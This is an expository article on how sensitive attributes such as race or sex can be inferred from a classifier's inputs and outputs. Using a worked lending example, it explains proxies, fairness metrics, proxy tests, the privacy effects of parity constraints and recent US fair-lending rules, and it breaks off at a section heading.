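# Inferring a sensitive attribute from a classifier's inputs and outputs, and separating the two sources of leakage

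## The problem and a worked lending example

Attribute inference means predicting a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, from other data about that person. It concerns any organisation that sorts people with a classifier, a program that takes in facts about a case and returns a category or a score. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, and employers use them to screen applications. Law or company policy often keeps race and sex out of these systems, but the remaining facts and the decisions may still reveal them. Fairness researchers study the problem because a decision may depend on the characteristic, and privacy researchers study it because someone may learn the characteristic without the person's consent.

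S is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic that should not influence the decision or be revealed by it. X is the features, everything the classifier receives about a person. Y is the true label, the outcome the classifier's designers want to predict, such as whether a loan applicant would repay. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the classifier's output, either a yes/no label or a score.

Information about the sensitive attribute S can leak in two ways. The feature channel is the information about S in the classifier's inputs X, regardless of what the classifier does with them. The output channel is the information about S in the classifier's output Ŷ. If someone predicts S from X and Ŷ together, their success rate does not show how much each contributed.

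### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 500 from group 1 and 500 from group 0. The town has a northern and a southern postcode. In group 1, 400 people live in the north and 100 in the south. In group 0, 100 live in the north and 400 in the south. Postcode is the only feature on record.

Three lenders each apply a different rule to these people. Under rule A, the lender denies everyone in the north. Under rule B, the lender decides by coin toss, and to keep the numbers exact, we assume that this denies exactly half of each group in each postcode. Under rule C, the lender denies only the group 1 members in the north, so the lender must know each northern applicant's group.

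| | Denials in group 1 | Denials in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Rule B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Rule C | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0 of 500 (0%) |

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

The obvious precaution is to delete S from the inputs, which is usually called fairness through unawareness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) formally defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if its decisions make no explicit use of a protected attribute, so any function that leaves S out of its inputs qualifies. The definition places no condition on how the remaining inputs relate to S. Rules A and B both satisfy it, and only rule C fails. A lender who rejects 80% of one group and 20% of the other therefore passes, as does a lender who decides by coin toss.

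Deletion fails because other columns repeat the deleted information. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that predicts S better than guessing does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which reveals it only through many entries taken together. Location is the standard example of a proxy for race, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) attributes its predictive power to societal bias. In the lending example, someone with no information can do no better than guess the same group for everyone, which is right for 500 applicants. Someone who knows the postcodes can guess "group 1" for the north and "group 0" for the south and be right for 800.

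A lender could also delete the proxies, but this can make its predictions worse. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) tested this on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Removing the sensitive features and the features most correlated with them made every classifier predict less well. The paper also concluded that unawareness, or removing only the sensitive features, is useless because a model can implicitly pick up the missing attribute from the proxies.

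Traces of S are present before anyone specifies a prediction task. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) withheld age and income from two datasets, the World Values Survey and a US census file, and then fitted a self-organising map, which arranges similar records near one another on a grid without using labels. One coordinate of the resulting map followed the withheld attributes with a rank correlation of up to 0.85, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Other common methods for compressing data reached at most 0.44 on the same test, so how plainly the attribute shows depends a good deal on the method. The paper also proved how far apart such an ordering places two groups. If a coordinate has an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.80 with a two-valued attribute that splits the population evenly, the two groups' averages on that coordinate lie 1.6 standard deviations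 apart. Any later system that ranks people by that coordinate will also separate the groups.

### Who infers the attribute, and from what

An auditor wants to know how a classifier treats groups. Auditors inside a company can usually see X and Ŷ for every applicant. They see Y only for approved applicants, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Often they do not have S at all. US law forbids lenders to use race as an input to consumer lending models, and many large companies choose not to ask their customers about it, as *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) explains. Auditors then work with an estimated group label for each person. A popular method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates the label from surname and location. Using an estimate is risky because decisions can be independent of the best available guess at S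 and still depend on S, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample.

An attacker wants to learn S for particular people. The attacker may know only a decision, or may also have features bought or looked up elsewhere, and in some cases can query the classifier and see its outputs. Guessing S only from known statistical associations (most people in the north belong to group 1), without using the classifier, is called imputation. Imputation would work equally well if the lender had never existed, so the lender's decisions did not reveal S. Both auditors and attackers may train an inference model, a second model that predicts S from features, outputs or both, using people whose group they already know.

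The classifier itself infers S only in a loose sense. Its training objective is to predict Y from X, with no term for predicting S. But if a feature that predicts repayment also predicts group, the fitted model will tend to use it, and its outputs will then differ by group even though it was never given S.

### Measuring decisions and guesses

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of a given decision. With Ŷ = 0 standing for a denial and Ŷ = 1 for an approval, the gap in denials is

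$$P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid S=0).$$

It comes to 60 percentage points under rule A, zero under rule B and 80 points under rule C.

This measure takes no account of who would have repaid. Equalised odds does: it is the condition that the output is independent of S among people with the same true label. For a yes/no output,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=0) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

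Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. The lending example does not yet include who would repay, so we cannot check equalised odds for rules A and C. Rule B satisfies it if the coin also falls evenly among those who would repay and among those who would default.

Other measures grade an inference model. Plain accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger. If 900 of 1,000 people belonged to group 0, a model that answered "group 0" every time would be right 90% of the time and would have found out nothing. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the shares of each group that the model identifies correctly. If Ŝ is the model's guess,

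$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\hat{S}=1 \mid S=1) + P(\hat{S}=0 \mid S=0)\right].$$

Guessing gives 50%. The postcode guess identifies 400 of 500 people in each group, which gives 80%.

Many models return a score and leave the cut-off to the user. For these the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen member of group 1 scores above a randomly chosen member of group 0, with ties counting half. If T₁ and T₀ are the two people's scores,

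$$\text{AUROC} = P(T_1 > T_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(T_1 = T_0).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the score is 1 for the north and 0 for the south. The group 1 member scores higher with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

Mutual information does not depend on any particular model's guesses. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, in bits:

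$$I(S;\hat{Y}) = \sum_{s,\hat{y}} P(s,\hat{y}) \log_2 \frac{P(s,\hat{y})}{P(s)\,P(\hat{y})}.$$

Mutual information equals zero exactly when the two variables are independent. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to restate fairness conditions in a common form, in which no demographic parity gap means I(S;Ŷ) = 0. Similarly, I(S;X) measures the feature channel. In the lending example the groups are equal in size, so uncertainty about S starts at 1 bit. Learning the postcode removes only 0.28 bits of it, even though guessing S from the postcode succeeds 80% of the time.

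Conditional mutual information is the same quantity computed among people who are alike in some respect and then averaged. For people with the same features it is

$$I(S;\hat{Y}\mid X) = \sum_{x} P(x) \sum_{s,\hat{y}} P(s,\hat{y}\mid x) \log_2 \frac{P(s,\hat{y}\mid x)}{P(s\mid x)\,P(\hat{y}\mid x)}.$$

The leakage beyond the features, I(S;Ŷ|X), is what the output Ŷ reveals about S to someone who already knows X. Replacing X with the label Y gives the leakage beyond the label, I(S;Ŷ|Y), which is zero exactly when equalised odds holds. Monnier and colleagues measure violations of equalised odds with a weighted sum of the information Ŷ gives about S among people with Y = 0 and among people with Y = 1. This sum equals I(S;Ŷ|Y) if each group's weight is its share of the population.

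### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking policy that falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes disparate impact as covering practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Evidence for a treatment claim concerns what went into the decision, either S itself or a feature chosen to stand in for it. Evidence for an impact claim starts with the output channel, meaning the decisions and their rates by group.

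Rule C is disparate treatment because it gives two neighbours in the north different answers based on their group. Rule A is open to a disparate impact claim, whose success would depend on the lender's reasons for avoiding the north. Rule A is also disparate treatment if the lender chose the postcode to exclude group 1, but no calculation on postcodes and decisions can establish that motive.

The difference has recently become more important for lenders. A rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that the 1974 act against credit discrimination does not authorise disparate-impact claims. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, and two civil-rights and community-development organisations sued over it in October. The rule still forbids neutral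 criteria that work as proxies if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour a protected group. Impact claims also survive under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court read in 2015 as allowing them, although the housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed to withdraw its regulations on such claims and leave them to the courts. Because these claims survive, some commenters on the CFPB rule asked for confirmation that lenders may keep estimating their applicants' demographic makeup.

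### The same score for two different lenders

Now suppose an auditor receives the postcodes and decisions from lenders A and B, trains a model to infer S from both columns together, and counts how often the model is correct.

Rule A denies every northerner and approves every southerner, so the decision carries the same information as the postcode. The best guess is "group 1" for the north and "group 0" for the south, which is right for 400 + 400 = 800 people, or 80%.

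Under rule B there are four combinations of postcode and decision. The lender denies 250 northerners, of whom 200 belong to group 1, and approves another 250, of whom 200 again belong to group 1. In the south, group 0 makes up 200 of the 250 denials and 200 of the 250 approvals. The best guess still follows the postcode and ignores the decision, and it is right for 4 × 200 = 800 people. That is 80% again, with the same balanced accuracy and the same AUROC as before. (Under rule C the figure would rise to 90%.)

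Lender A denies group 1 four times as often as group 0, and lender B denies both groups equally often. An auditor who knew only the 80% figure could not tell which lender was which.

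## How features reveal the attribute

An auditor could have reached the same 80% from the postcodes without seeing any loan decisions. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) use the term proxy capacity for how well someone could reconstruct a protected characteristic from a feature, and distinguish it from proxy use, the feature's influence on a model's predictions. For instance, a photograph of a face has a high capacity to reveal skin colour, but a program that processes the photograph may not use that information. Capacity depends only on the features and the people, so an auditor can measure it before anyone builds a classifier.

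### Simple and complex proxies

A simple proxy is a feature that predicts S by itself. The Adult income dataset has a column that gives each person's relationship to the head of the household. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, 19,715 are male, and of the 2,331 wives, 2,328 are female.

A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal S in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Suppose the school has 1,000 living graduates. The 200 who left before the change are all men, and the 800 who left afterwards are half men and half women. Someone who knows only that a person attended the school can guess "man" and be right 60% of the time. Graduation year alone gives hardly any information about sex. Someone who knows both the school and an early graduation year can be certain that the person is a man.

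In the extreme case, neither feature alone carries any information about S. Suppose applicants answer two yes/no questions, the four combinations of answers are equally common, and group 1 is exactly the people who gave the same answer twice. For each question, half of those who said yes belong to group 1, and so do half of those who said no. Either answer alone therefore leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about S, but the two together remove it.

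Real datasets more often contain many weak signals. The self-organising map of Bingham and colleagues had its highest rank correlation with age in the Canadian survey data, where it used 22 questions on ethics and morals, none of which had a correlation with age stronger than 0.35. In the census file, the researchers first deleted every column whose correlation with the withheld attribute exceeded 0.3, as a careful data team might. The strongest remaining correlation with age was 0.27, yet the map had a rank correlation of 0.83 with age. The map cannot contain more information about S than its input features, so the leak was already in the data.

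It is less clear why this method did so much better than the others. The coordinate measures how far a person's answers lie from the nearest pattern stored in the map. The paper's proofs show that, under certain conditions, neighbouring cells of the map have similar values of the attribute, but not that a single ordered axis will appear. The experiments cover only attributes with a natural order, so they don't show whether race or sex would emerge in the same way.

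### Training a model to predict the attribute

An auditor can measure the feature channel directly by training an inference model on X. The auditor sets aside some of the people whose group is known, trains the model on the rest, then scores it on those set aside and compares the result with guessing. A flexible model scored on the same people it was trained on could do well by memorising them.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed an early version of this test. It scored the model by its balanced error rate, which is 100% minus the balanced accuracy, and connected the score to a rule of thumb from US employment regulators. Under this "80% rule", a selection process has disparate impact if one group's selection rate is at most 80% of the other's.

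Suppose a lender approves 40% of group 1. It breaches the rule if it approves at least 50% of group 0. An observer could then guess "group 0" for every approval and "group 1" for every denial. At a 50% approval rate for group 0, the observer would be wrong about 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, a balanced error of 45%. So if nobody can predict S from the features with an error of 45% or less, no classifier that uses only those features and approves 40% of group 1 can breach the rule. In general, the threshold is 50% minus one-eighth of group 1's approval rate. In the lending example, an observer can predict S from postcodes with an error of 20%, well below the threshold, so a lender that uses postcodes could breach the rule, as lender A does, though lender B does not.

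It is hard to show that nobody can predict the attribute from the features, because a failed attempt shows only that one particular model failed. Feldman and colleagues note that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive. Weerts and colleagues suggest that the auditor use the same kind of model as the deployed system, so that the audit can find whatever relationships that system could find.

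*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measured the feature channel for eight pairs of dataset and attribute, using linear models for tabular data and neural networks for medical images. To test the effect of biased training labels, the paper also changed every favourable label in the disadvantaged group to an unfavourable one, trained a classifier on the result, and tested it on unaltered data. It then compared the groups' true positive rates, the share of people with a favourable true label who also receive a favourable prediction.

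| Dataset and attribute | AUROC for predicting S from X | Gap in true positive rates, original labels | Gap after flipping the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| US communities and crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
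| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| US census employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The biased labels did the most harm where the features revealed S well, because a classifier can learn to penalise a group only if the features predict who belongs to it. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the table alone is weak evidence. In a second, more convincing experiment, the experimenters removed the strongest proxies from the Adult data one at a time, and the same label bias did less harm as S became harder to predict.

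### What averages miss

AUROC, correlation and mutual information all summarise a whole population, so they can hide a few people whose group is certain. Suppose the loan form had an optional box for membership of a local club, and ten of the 1,000 applicants ticked it, all of them from group 1. The box has a correlation of only 0.10 with S, a mutual information of 0.01 bits, and an AUROC of 0.51, which is barely better than guessing. Yet it reveals the group of those ten people with certainty.

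The same thing happens on a larger scale in the Adult data. Weerts and colleagues report a mutual information of 0.271 between relationship status and sex using natural logarithms, which is 0.39 bits out of 0.92 bits of uncertainty about sex. This figure is an average over people whose relationship status reveals their sex to very different degrees. The column identifies sex almost perfectly for husbands and wives, who make up 45% of the dataset, and much less well for everyone else. The native country column contains a rarer case, in which all 23 people born in Laos are in the Asian or Pacific Islander category.

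Lenders often rely on these averages. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), compliance staff and other practitioners described looking for features "highly correlated with a prohibited basis" and sorting variables into green, yellow and red lists. One complained that regulators had given no concrete metrics for discrimination testing.

### The distributional proxy test

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes looking at a feature's most revealing value instead of its average. Sharma works at Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has pending patent applications on the methods. Lenders have a commercial interest in a test that lets them keep useful features, so the choice of threshold deserves particular attention.

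The test takes one group at a time. The auditor divides the feature into regions, which may be single categories or ranges of a number, and calculates the share of group members in each. The feature counts as a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold T:

$$\max_R P(S=1 \mid X \in R) \ge T.$$

A fixed threshold such as 95% would treat groups of different sizes unequally. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in a region belongs to the group are the odds in the whole population multiplied by the strength of the evidence, B:

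$$\frac{P(S=1\mid X\in R)}{P(S=0\mid X\in R)} = B \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}, \qquad B=\frac{P(X\in R\mid S=1)}{P(X\in R\mid S=0)}.$$

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. A 95% share means odds of 19 to 1. If the group is half the population, its starting odds are 1 to 1, so B must be 19. If the group is 3% of the population, its starting odds are 3 to 97, so B must be 19 × 97/3, or about 614, and hardly any feature would count as a proxy for a minority this small.

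Sharma therefore fixes B and lets the threshold vary. Solving the equation for the share gives

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

| Group's share of population | B needed to reach a fixed 95% | T when B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

In the lending example, group 1 makes up 80% of the north, so the postcode has B = 4. It passes the test if the limit on B is 19 (T = 95%), so the organisation can keep it, but fails if the limit is 3 (T = 75%). Sharma lets each organisation choose the limit and suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points.

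On synthetic data, the test found concentrations that average measures missed. One feature had a region covering a tenth of the records, in which 83% belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population. The feature's correlation with membership was 0.02 and its AUROC was 0.52, but the test statistic was 0.78. Sharma calculated the AUROC by ranking people on the raw feature, which explains part of this contrast. An inference model that learned where the region was would have scored about 0.70. The contrast is more robust for a rare value covering 1% of records, where even an ideal model would reach only 0.52. Both features were designed to be exactly at the threshold of 0.83 but scored below it, probably because Sharma uses a cautious lower estimate for each region. The test will therefore tend to miss borderline cases.

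Sharma then applied the test to the Adult data with B = 19. It identified "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. Work in a private household was also a proxy for female, since women held 94% of those jobs. For race, the test identified particular countries of birth, including the Philippines, China and Vietnam for Asian or Pacific Islander, and Jamaica and Haiti for Black. Mutual information instead ranked birth in the United States above all of those Asian countries as an indicator of the Asian or Pacific Islander category, although only 1% of people born in the US belonged to it. This is because mutual information also counts evidence against membership, and the US-born are by far the largest group.

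A flagged value does not always identify people reliably. The "other" race category makes up 0.8% of the dataset, which puts its threshold at 14%. Birth in Ecuador exceeds that threshold because 12 of the 45 people born there are in the category, but guessing "other" for all 45 would be wrong for 33 of them. The flag shows that the odds rose sharply from a very low level. It also does not settle the legal question, because, as Weerts and colleagues point out, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a country of birth cannot by itself justify a presumption about ethnic origin.

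### Adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it

Lenders usually remove a feature that fails such a review, which makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. Feldman and colleagues proposed repairing the feature instead, by assigning the same new value to people who have the same rank within their own groups. In their invented example, men's test scores average 400 with a standard deviation of 50, and women's average 550 with a standard deviation of 100. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The repaired scores have the same distribution in both groups. However, the method requires data on each person's group, including for new applicants, and it repairs each feature separately.

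Sharma's feature adjuster needs S only during training. It adds a correction to the proxy, and a model g calculates that correction from the person's other, non-proxy features:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x_{\text{proxy}} + g(x_{\text{other}}).$$

Training reduces the largest share of group members in any region and penalizes large corrections. A maximum over fixed regions changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth approximation in which each record belongs partly to several nearby regions.

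Sharma tried this on Californian census data, where low educational attainment was a proxy for the category "some other race alone". Removing education lowered the AUROC for predicting high income from 0.896 to 0.887. With the penalty at a middle setting, adjusting education reduced its largest group share from 0.29 to 0.16 and kept 77% of its contribution to the prediction. Random noise strong enough to reduce the share to 0.20 eliminated that contribution. The experiment used B = 3, but education would have passed the test at B = 19, the value Sharma used elsewhere.

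The adjustment hides S only from someone who sees the adjusted feature without the others. The lender's model also receives the other features, and the correction is a function of them. Anyone who knows g can subtract the correction and recover the original value exactly, and a flexible model could learn to do much the same. Together, the features therefore carry as much information about S as they did before the adjustment.

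### Limits of testing one feature at a time

Both methods fail in the case of the two matching answers. Each answer has the same distribution in both groups, so each passes the distributional proxy test, and Feldman and colleagues' repair leaves both unchanged. Together, the answers still reveal everyone's group. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still jointly reveal S, and leaves that risk to disparate impact testing. US lenders have had less federal pressure to do this testing since the CFPB's rule took effect in July.

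The law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart's lending model under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021), one of the groups, reported that the model's variables "standing alone" did not appear to be proxies for race or national origin, but noted inherent limits in analysing how variables interact. In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) again found no quantitative evidence of close proxies, but did find lower approval rates for Black applicants. These findings are compatible because a model can produce unequal outcomes without containing any proxy, as Relman Colfax had explained in an earlier report. Complex proxies could also explain the findings, and testing variables one at a time cannot show which explanation is correct.

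The result also depends on how the auditor draws the regions. The largest share equals the group's share of the population if everyone is in one region, and is always 100% if each person has their own. Otherwise, a boundary in the wrong place can hide a proxy. Suppose the lender also records income and the auditor sorts the 1,000 applicants into ten bands of 100. If one band contains 96 members of group 1, income fails the test at B = 19. But if the boundaries shift so that half of those 100 people fall into one band and half into the next, and the rest of group 1 is spread evenly, group 1 makes up about 70% of each of those two bands and income passes. Overlapping windows avoid this problem but create nearly as many regions as records, so some will look revealing by chance. To limit such false alarms on the Adult data, Sharma left out values with fewer than 30 records, which excluded the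 23 people from Laos.

When an auditor has only estimated group labels, the estimates pull each region's share towards the population average, so Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This correction fails for postcodes if the estimates were based on addresses.

None of these tests can distinguish lender A from lender B, because both hold the same postcodes for the same people.

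## How outputs alone reveal the attribute

Someone who sees only the lenders' approvals and denials, without postcodes, can guess that each denied applicant belongs to group 1. This guess works well for lender A's applicants but no better than chance for lender B's.

An auditor can test outputs the same way as features, by training an inference model on the classifier's outputs for people whose group is on record. An attacker can also train such a model and apply it to people whose group they don't know. Neither needs the features or any knowledge of how the classifier works. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) adds that such a test should count only what the attacker gains over ordinary imputation. Balanced accuracy already includes part of this comparison, because someone who knows only the group sizes can do no better than 50%.

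### The best guess from a yes/no decision

With a yes/no output, an inference model has only four strategies. It can guess group 1 for everyone, guess group 0 for everyone, guess group 1 for each denial, or guess group 1 for each approval. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, proved that the best of these has a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{demographic parity gap}\right).$$

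The proof is short. Guessing the same group for everyone identifies all of one group and none of the other, which gives 50%. Now let d₁ and d₀ be the two groups' denial rates. Guessing group 1 for each denial and group 0 for each approval identifies a share d₁ of group 1 and a share 1 − d₀ of group 0, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_1 + 1 - d_0\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + d_1 - d_0\right).$$

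The reverse strategy gives ½(1 − d₁ + d₀). The larger of the two values is ½(1 + |d₁ − d₀|), where |d₁ − d₀| is the parity gap. Choosing between strategies at random averages their results, so it cannot do better than the best one.

Rule A has a gap of 0.6, so the formula gives 80%. Counting confirms this, because Rule A denied 400 of the 500 people in group 1 and approved 400 of the 500 in group 0. Rule B has no gap, so the formula gives 50%. Rule C has a gap of 0.8, which gives 90%, and the guess correctly identifies 400 people in group 1 and all 500 in group 0. For lender B, the figure was 80% when the auditor also had the postcodes, and all of that success came from the postcodes.

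For a yes/no decision, the inference test measures the parity gap on a different scale. An auditor who has each person's group on record can just count the denials in each group. The 45% error threshold in the 80% rule example follows from the same formula, because the two approval rates differ by 10 percentage points.

### Scores reveal more than decisions

Training an inference model becomes worthwhile when the output is a score. Suppose a lender denies half of each group, as under rule B, but also reports a score out of 100. Denied applicants all score 20, while approved applicants score 60 in group 1 and 90 in group 0. The decisions reveal nothing about S, but the scores identify the group of every approved applicant. Someone who guesses group 0 for a score of 90 and group 1 for any other score correctly identifies all of group 1 and half of group 0, a balanced accuracy of 75%.

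The formula extends to scores if we replace the parity gap with the largest difference between the groups over any set A of score values:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_A \left[P(\hat{Y} \in A \mid S=1) - P(\hat{Y} \in A \mid S=0)\right]\right).$$

In the example, the most revealing set contains the scores 20 and 60, which cover all of group 1 and half of group 0. The best balanced accuracy falls to 50% only when the score is independent of S, a result that Aalmoes and colleagues also proved.

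They compared decisions and scores on four datasets. For each, they trained a neural network without race or sex among its inputs and set aside a fifth of the records. They used 80% of those set-aside records to train an inference model and the rest to test it. For Census, a version of the Adult income data, they used 24,752 people's records to train the classifier, 4,950 to train the inference model and 1,238 to test it. The table gives average balanced accuracies over ten runs.

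| Dataset and target | Race from labels | Race from scores | Sex from labels | Sex from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income | 56% | 61% | 58% | 68% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 62% | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| MEPS, heavy use of medical care | 53% | 60% | 55% | 62% |
| LFW, over 35 (from a photograph) | 61% | 61% | 78% | 79% |

Scores revealed more than labels for both attributes in Census and MEPS, and the same amount in COMPAS. The ordinary cut-off in COMPAS may already be close to the score at which the groups differ most, in which case the full score would add little information. By the formula, the 78% for sex in the photographs corresponds to a gap of about 56 percentage points between the shares of men and women whom the network classified as over 35.

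These figures depend on the inference model's cut-off. About 90% of the people in Census are white, so a model that estimates the probability of being white will put nearly everyone above 50%. With the usual 50% cut-off, it predicts "white" almost every time and has a balanced accuracy of 50%, which looks like perfect privacy. The paper's method, AdaptAIA, moves the cut-off to balance correct and false identifications, which raised balanced accuracy for race from 50% to 61%. An auditor who keeps the default cut-off can therefore miss a leak when one group is small.

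*Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) showed that a provider can also train a classifier whose scores predict the intended target accurately and secretly encode S. In one experiment, the classifier output only the probability that the person in a photograph was smiling, and the provider could infer from it whether the person was white. Ordinary classifiers revealed little by comparison, although any accurate output reveals something about S when S and the target are correlated. Equal rates of yes/no decisions across groups don't rule out this kind of encoding, because the exact score can carry the information.

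### What parity costs and how well it works

If a decision satisfies demographic parity exactly, no inference model can predict the attribute from it alone better than by guessing, however the model was trained. To find out how much parity reduces the decision's accuracy, we need to know who would repay. Suppose that 40% of northerners and 90% of southerners would repay, whichever group they belong to. Then 250 of the 500 people in group 1 would repay (160 from the north and 90 from the south), and so would 400 of the 500 in group 0 (40 from the north and 360 from the south).

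A lender who knew all this would approve 50% of group 1 and 80% of group 0. To make the two rates equal, the lender would have to make the wrong decision on at least 150 of the 1,000 applicants, by denying people who would repay, approving people who would default, or both.

Aalmoes and colleagues tested two ways of imposing parity. Exponentiated gradient descent finds a randomised mixture of classifiers that is as accurate as possible while keeping the parity gap small. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier alongside a second network, which is trained to infer S from the classifier's scores, and penalises the classifier when that network succeeds. Both methods brought the accuracy of inferring S close to 50%. Exponentiated gradient descent reduced the classifier's own accuracy by 15% on Census and 5% on MEPS.

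*DIKAIOS*, an earlier paper by the same team (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), reported less encouraging results. It presented an auditing tool that also uses an adjustable cut-off, and applied it to similar fairness methods on five datasets. The effect on leakage varied widely with the proportions of the groups. The two findings are compatible because the theorem covers exact parity, which a training method only approximates. A lender that has imposed a parity constraint still needs to measure the leakage afterwards, using the scores if anyone outside can see them.

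### When a fair and an unfair version are both visible

The guarantee also assumes that the observer sees only one version of the classifier. Suppose group 1's scores have the same distribution as group 0's, but shifted down by 10 points, and the lender corrects this by adding 10 points to each group 1 score. The new scores have identical distributions in the two groups and on their own reveal nothing about S. But anyone who kept the old scores can identify the members of group 1, because their scores are the ones that rose by 10.

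Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found the same effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on samples deliberately skewed to include nine images of one sex for every image of the other, then trained fairer versions by blending images of the two sexes. They tried to infer sex from the scores of the original network, the fairer version and both together.

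| Dataset and target | Original version | Fairer version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| UTKFace, race | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| FairFace, race | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |

On CelebA, the inference model did slightly worse than chance when given only the fairer version's scores, and reversing every guess would have given only 52.5% accuracy. With both versions' scores, it inferred the attribute correctly for three people in four. The attack grew stronger as the two versions differed more in fairness, so a more thorough correction leaked more to anyone who could compare them. In this experiment, the correction also raised the smile classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%, probably because the test data were balanced while the original training data were heavily skewed.

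An attacker could obtain both sets of scores by recording a service's outputs over time, or by complaining about bias and waiting for the correction. The lender can respond by publishing only decisions, rounding its scores, or never releasing the original version's scores. Tian and colleagues also tested differentially private training, which adds noise to limit each training record's influence on the model. It lowered the combined attack's performance on CelebA from 75.2% to 57.3%, but also made the classifier somewhat less accurate.

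The fairer CelebA network still encoded the attribute in its internal features. An attacker who could read the last layer of features inferred sex correctly 83.4% of the time from the original network and 82.9% from the fairer one. A company that shares such features needs to protect them separately. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026) proposes training three networks together to do this. The first transforms the applicants' data, the second makes predictions from the transformed data under a penalty for any parity gap, and the third is trained to infer S from the transformed data so that the first learns to prevent it.

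### Why equalised odds leaves the attribute inferable

Equalised odds gives weaker protection than parity when the groups differ in their true labels. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of each group that would repay. Let t be the approval rate among people who would repay and f the approval rate among people who would default. Under equalised odds both groups share the same t and f, so the approval rate in group s is

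$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=s) = t\,p_s + f\,(1-p_s) = f + (t-f)\,p_s.$$

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$\text{parity gap} = |t-f| \times |p_1-p_0|.$$

This is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if t = f, which would make the decision useless for predicting repayment. Aalmoes and colleagues proved this and found neither case likely in practice. In the three tabular datasets, the groups' rates of the true label differed by 5 to 27 percentage points.

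Suppose a fourth lender has better information about its applicants. Its rule, D, approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. That is 200 + 50 = 250 people in group 1 and 320 + 20 = 340 in group 0. The gap in approval rates is 18 percentage points, which is the 30-point gap in repayment rates multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the 80% and 20% approval rates. The best guess at S from the decision has a balanced accuracy of 59%. Lender D treats equally creditworthy people alike, but its decisions still reveal something about S because creditworthiness is correlated with S.

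### Subtracting what the true labels reveal

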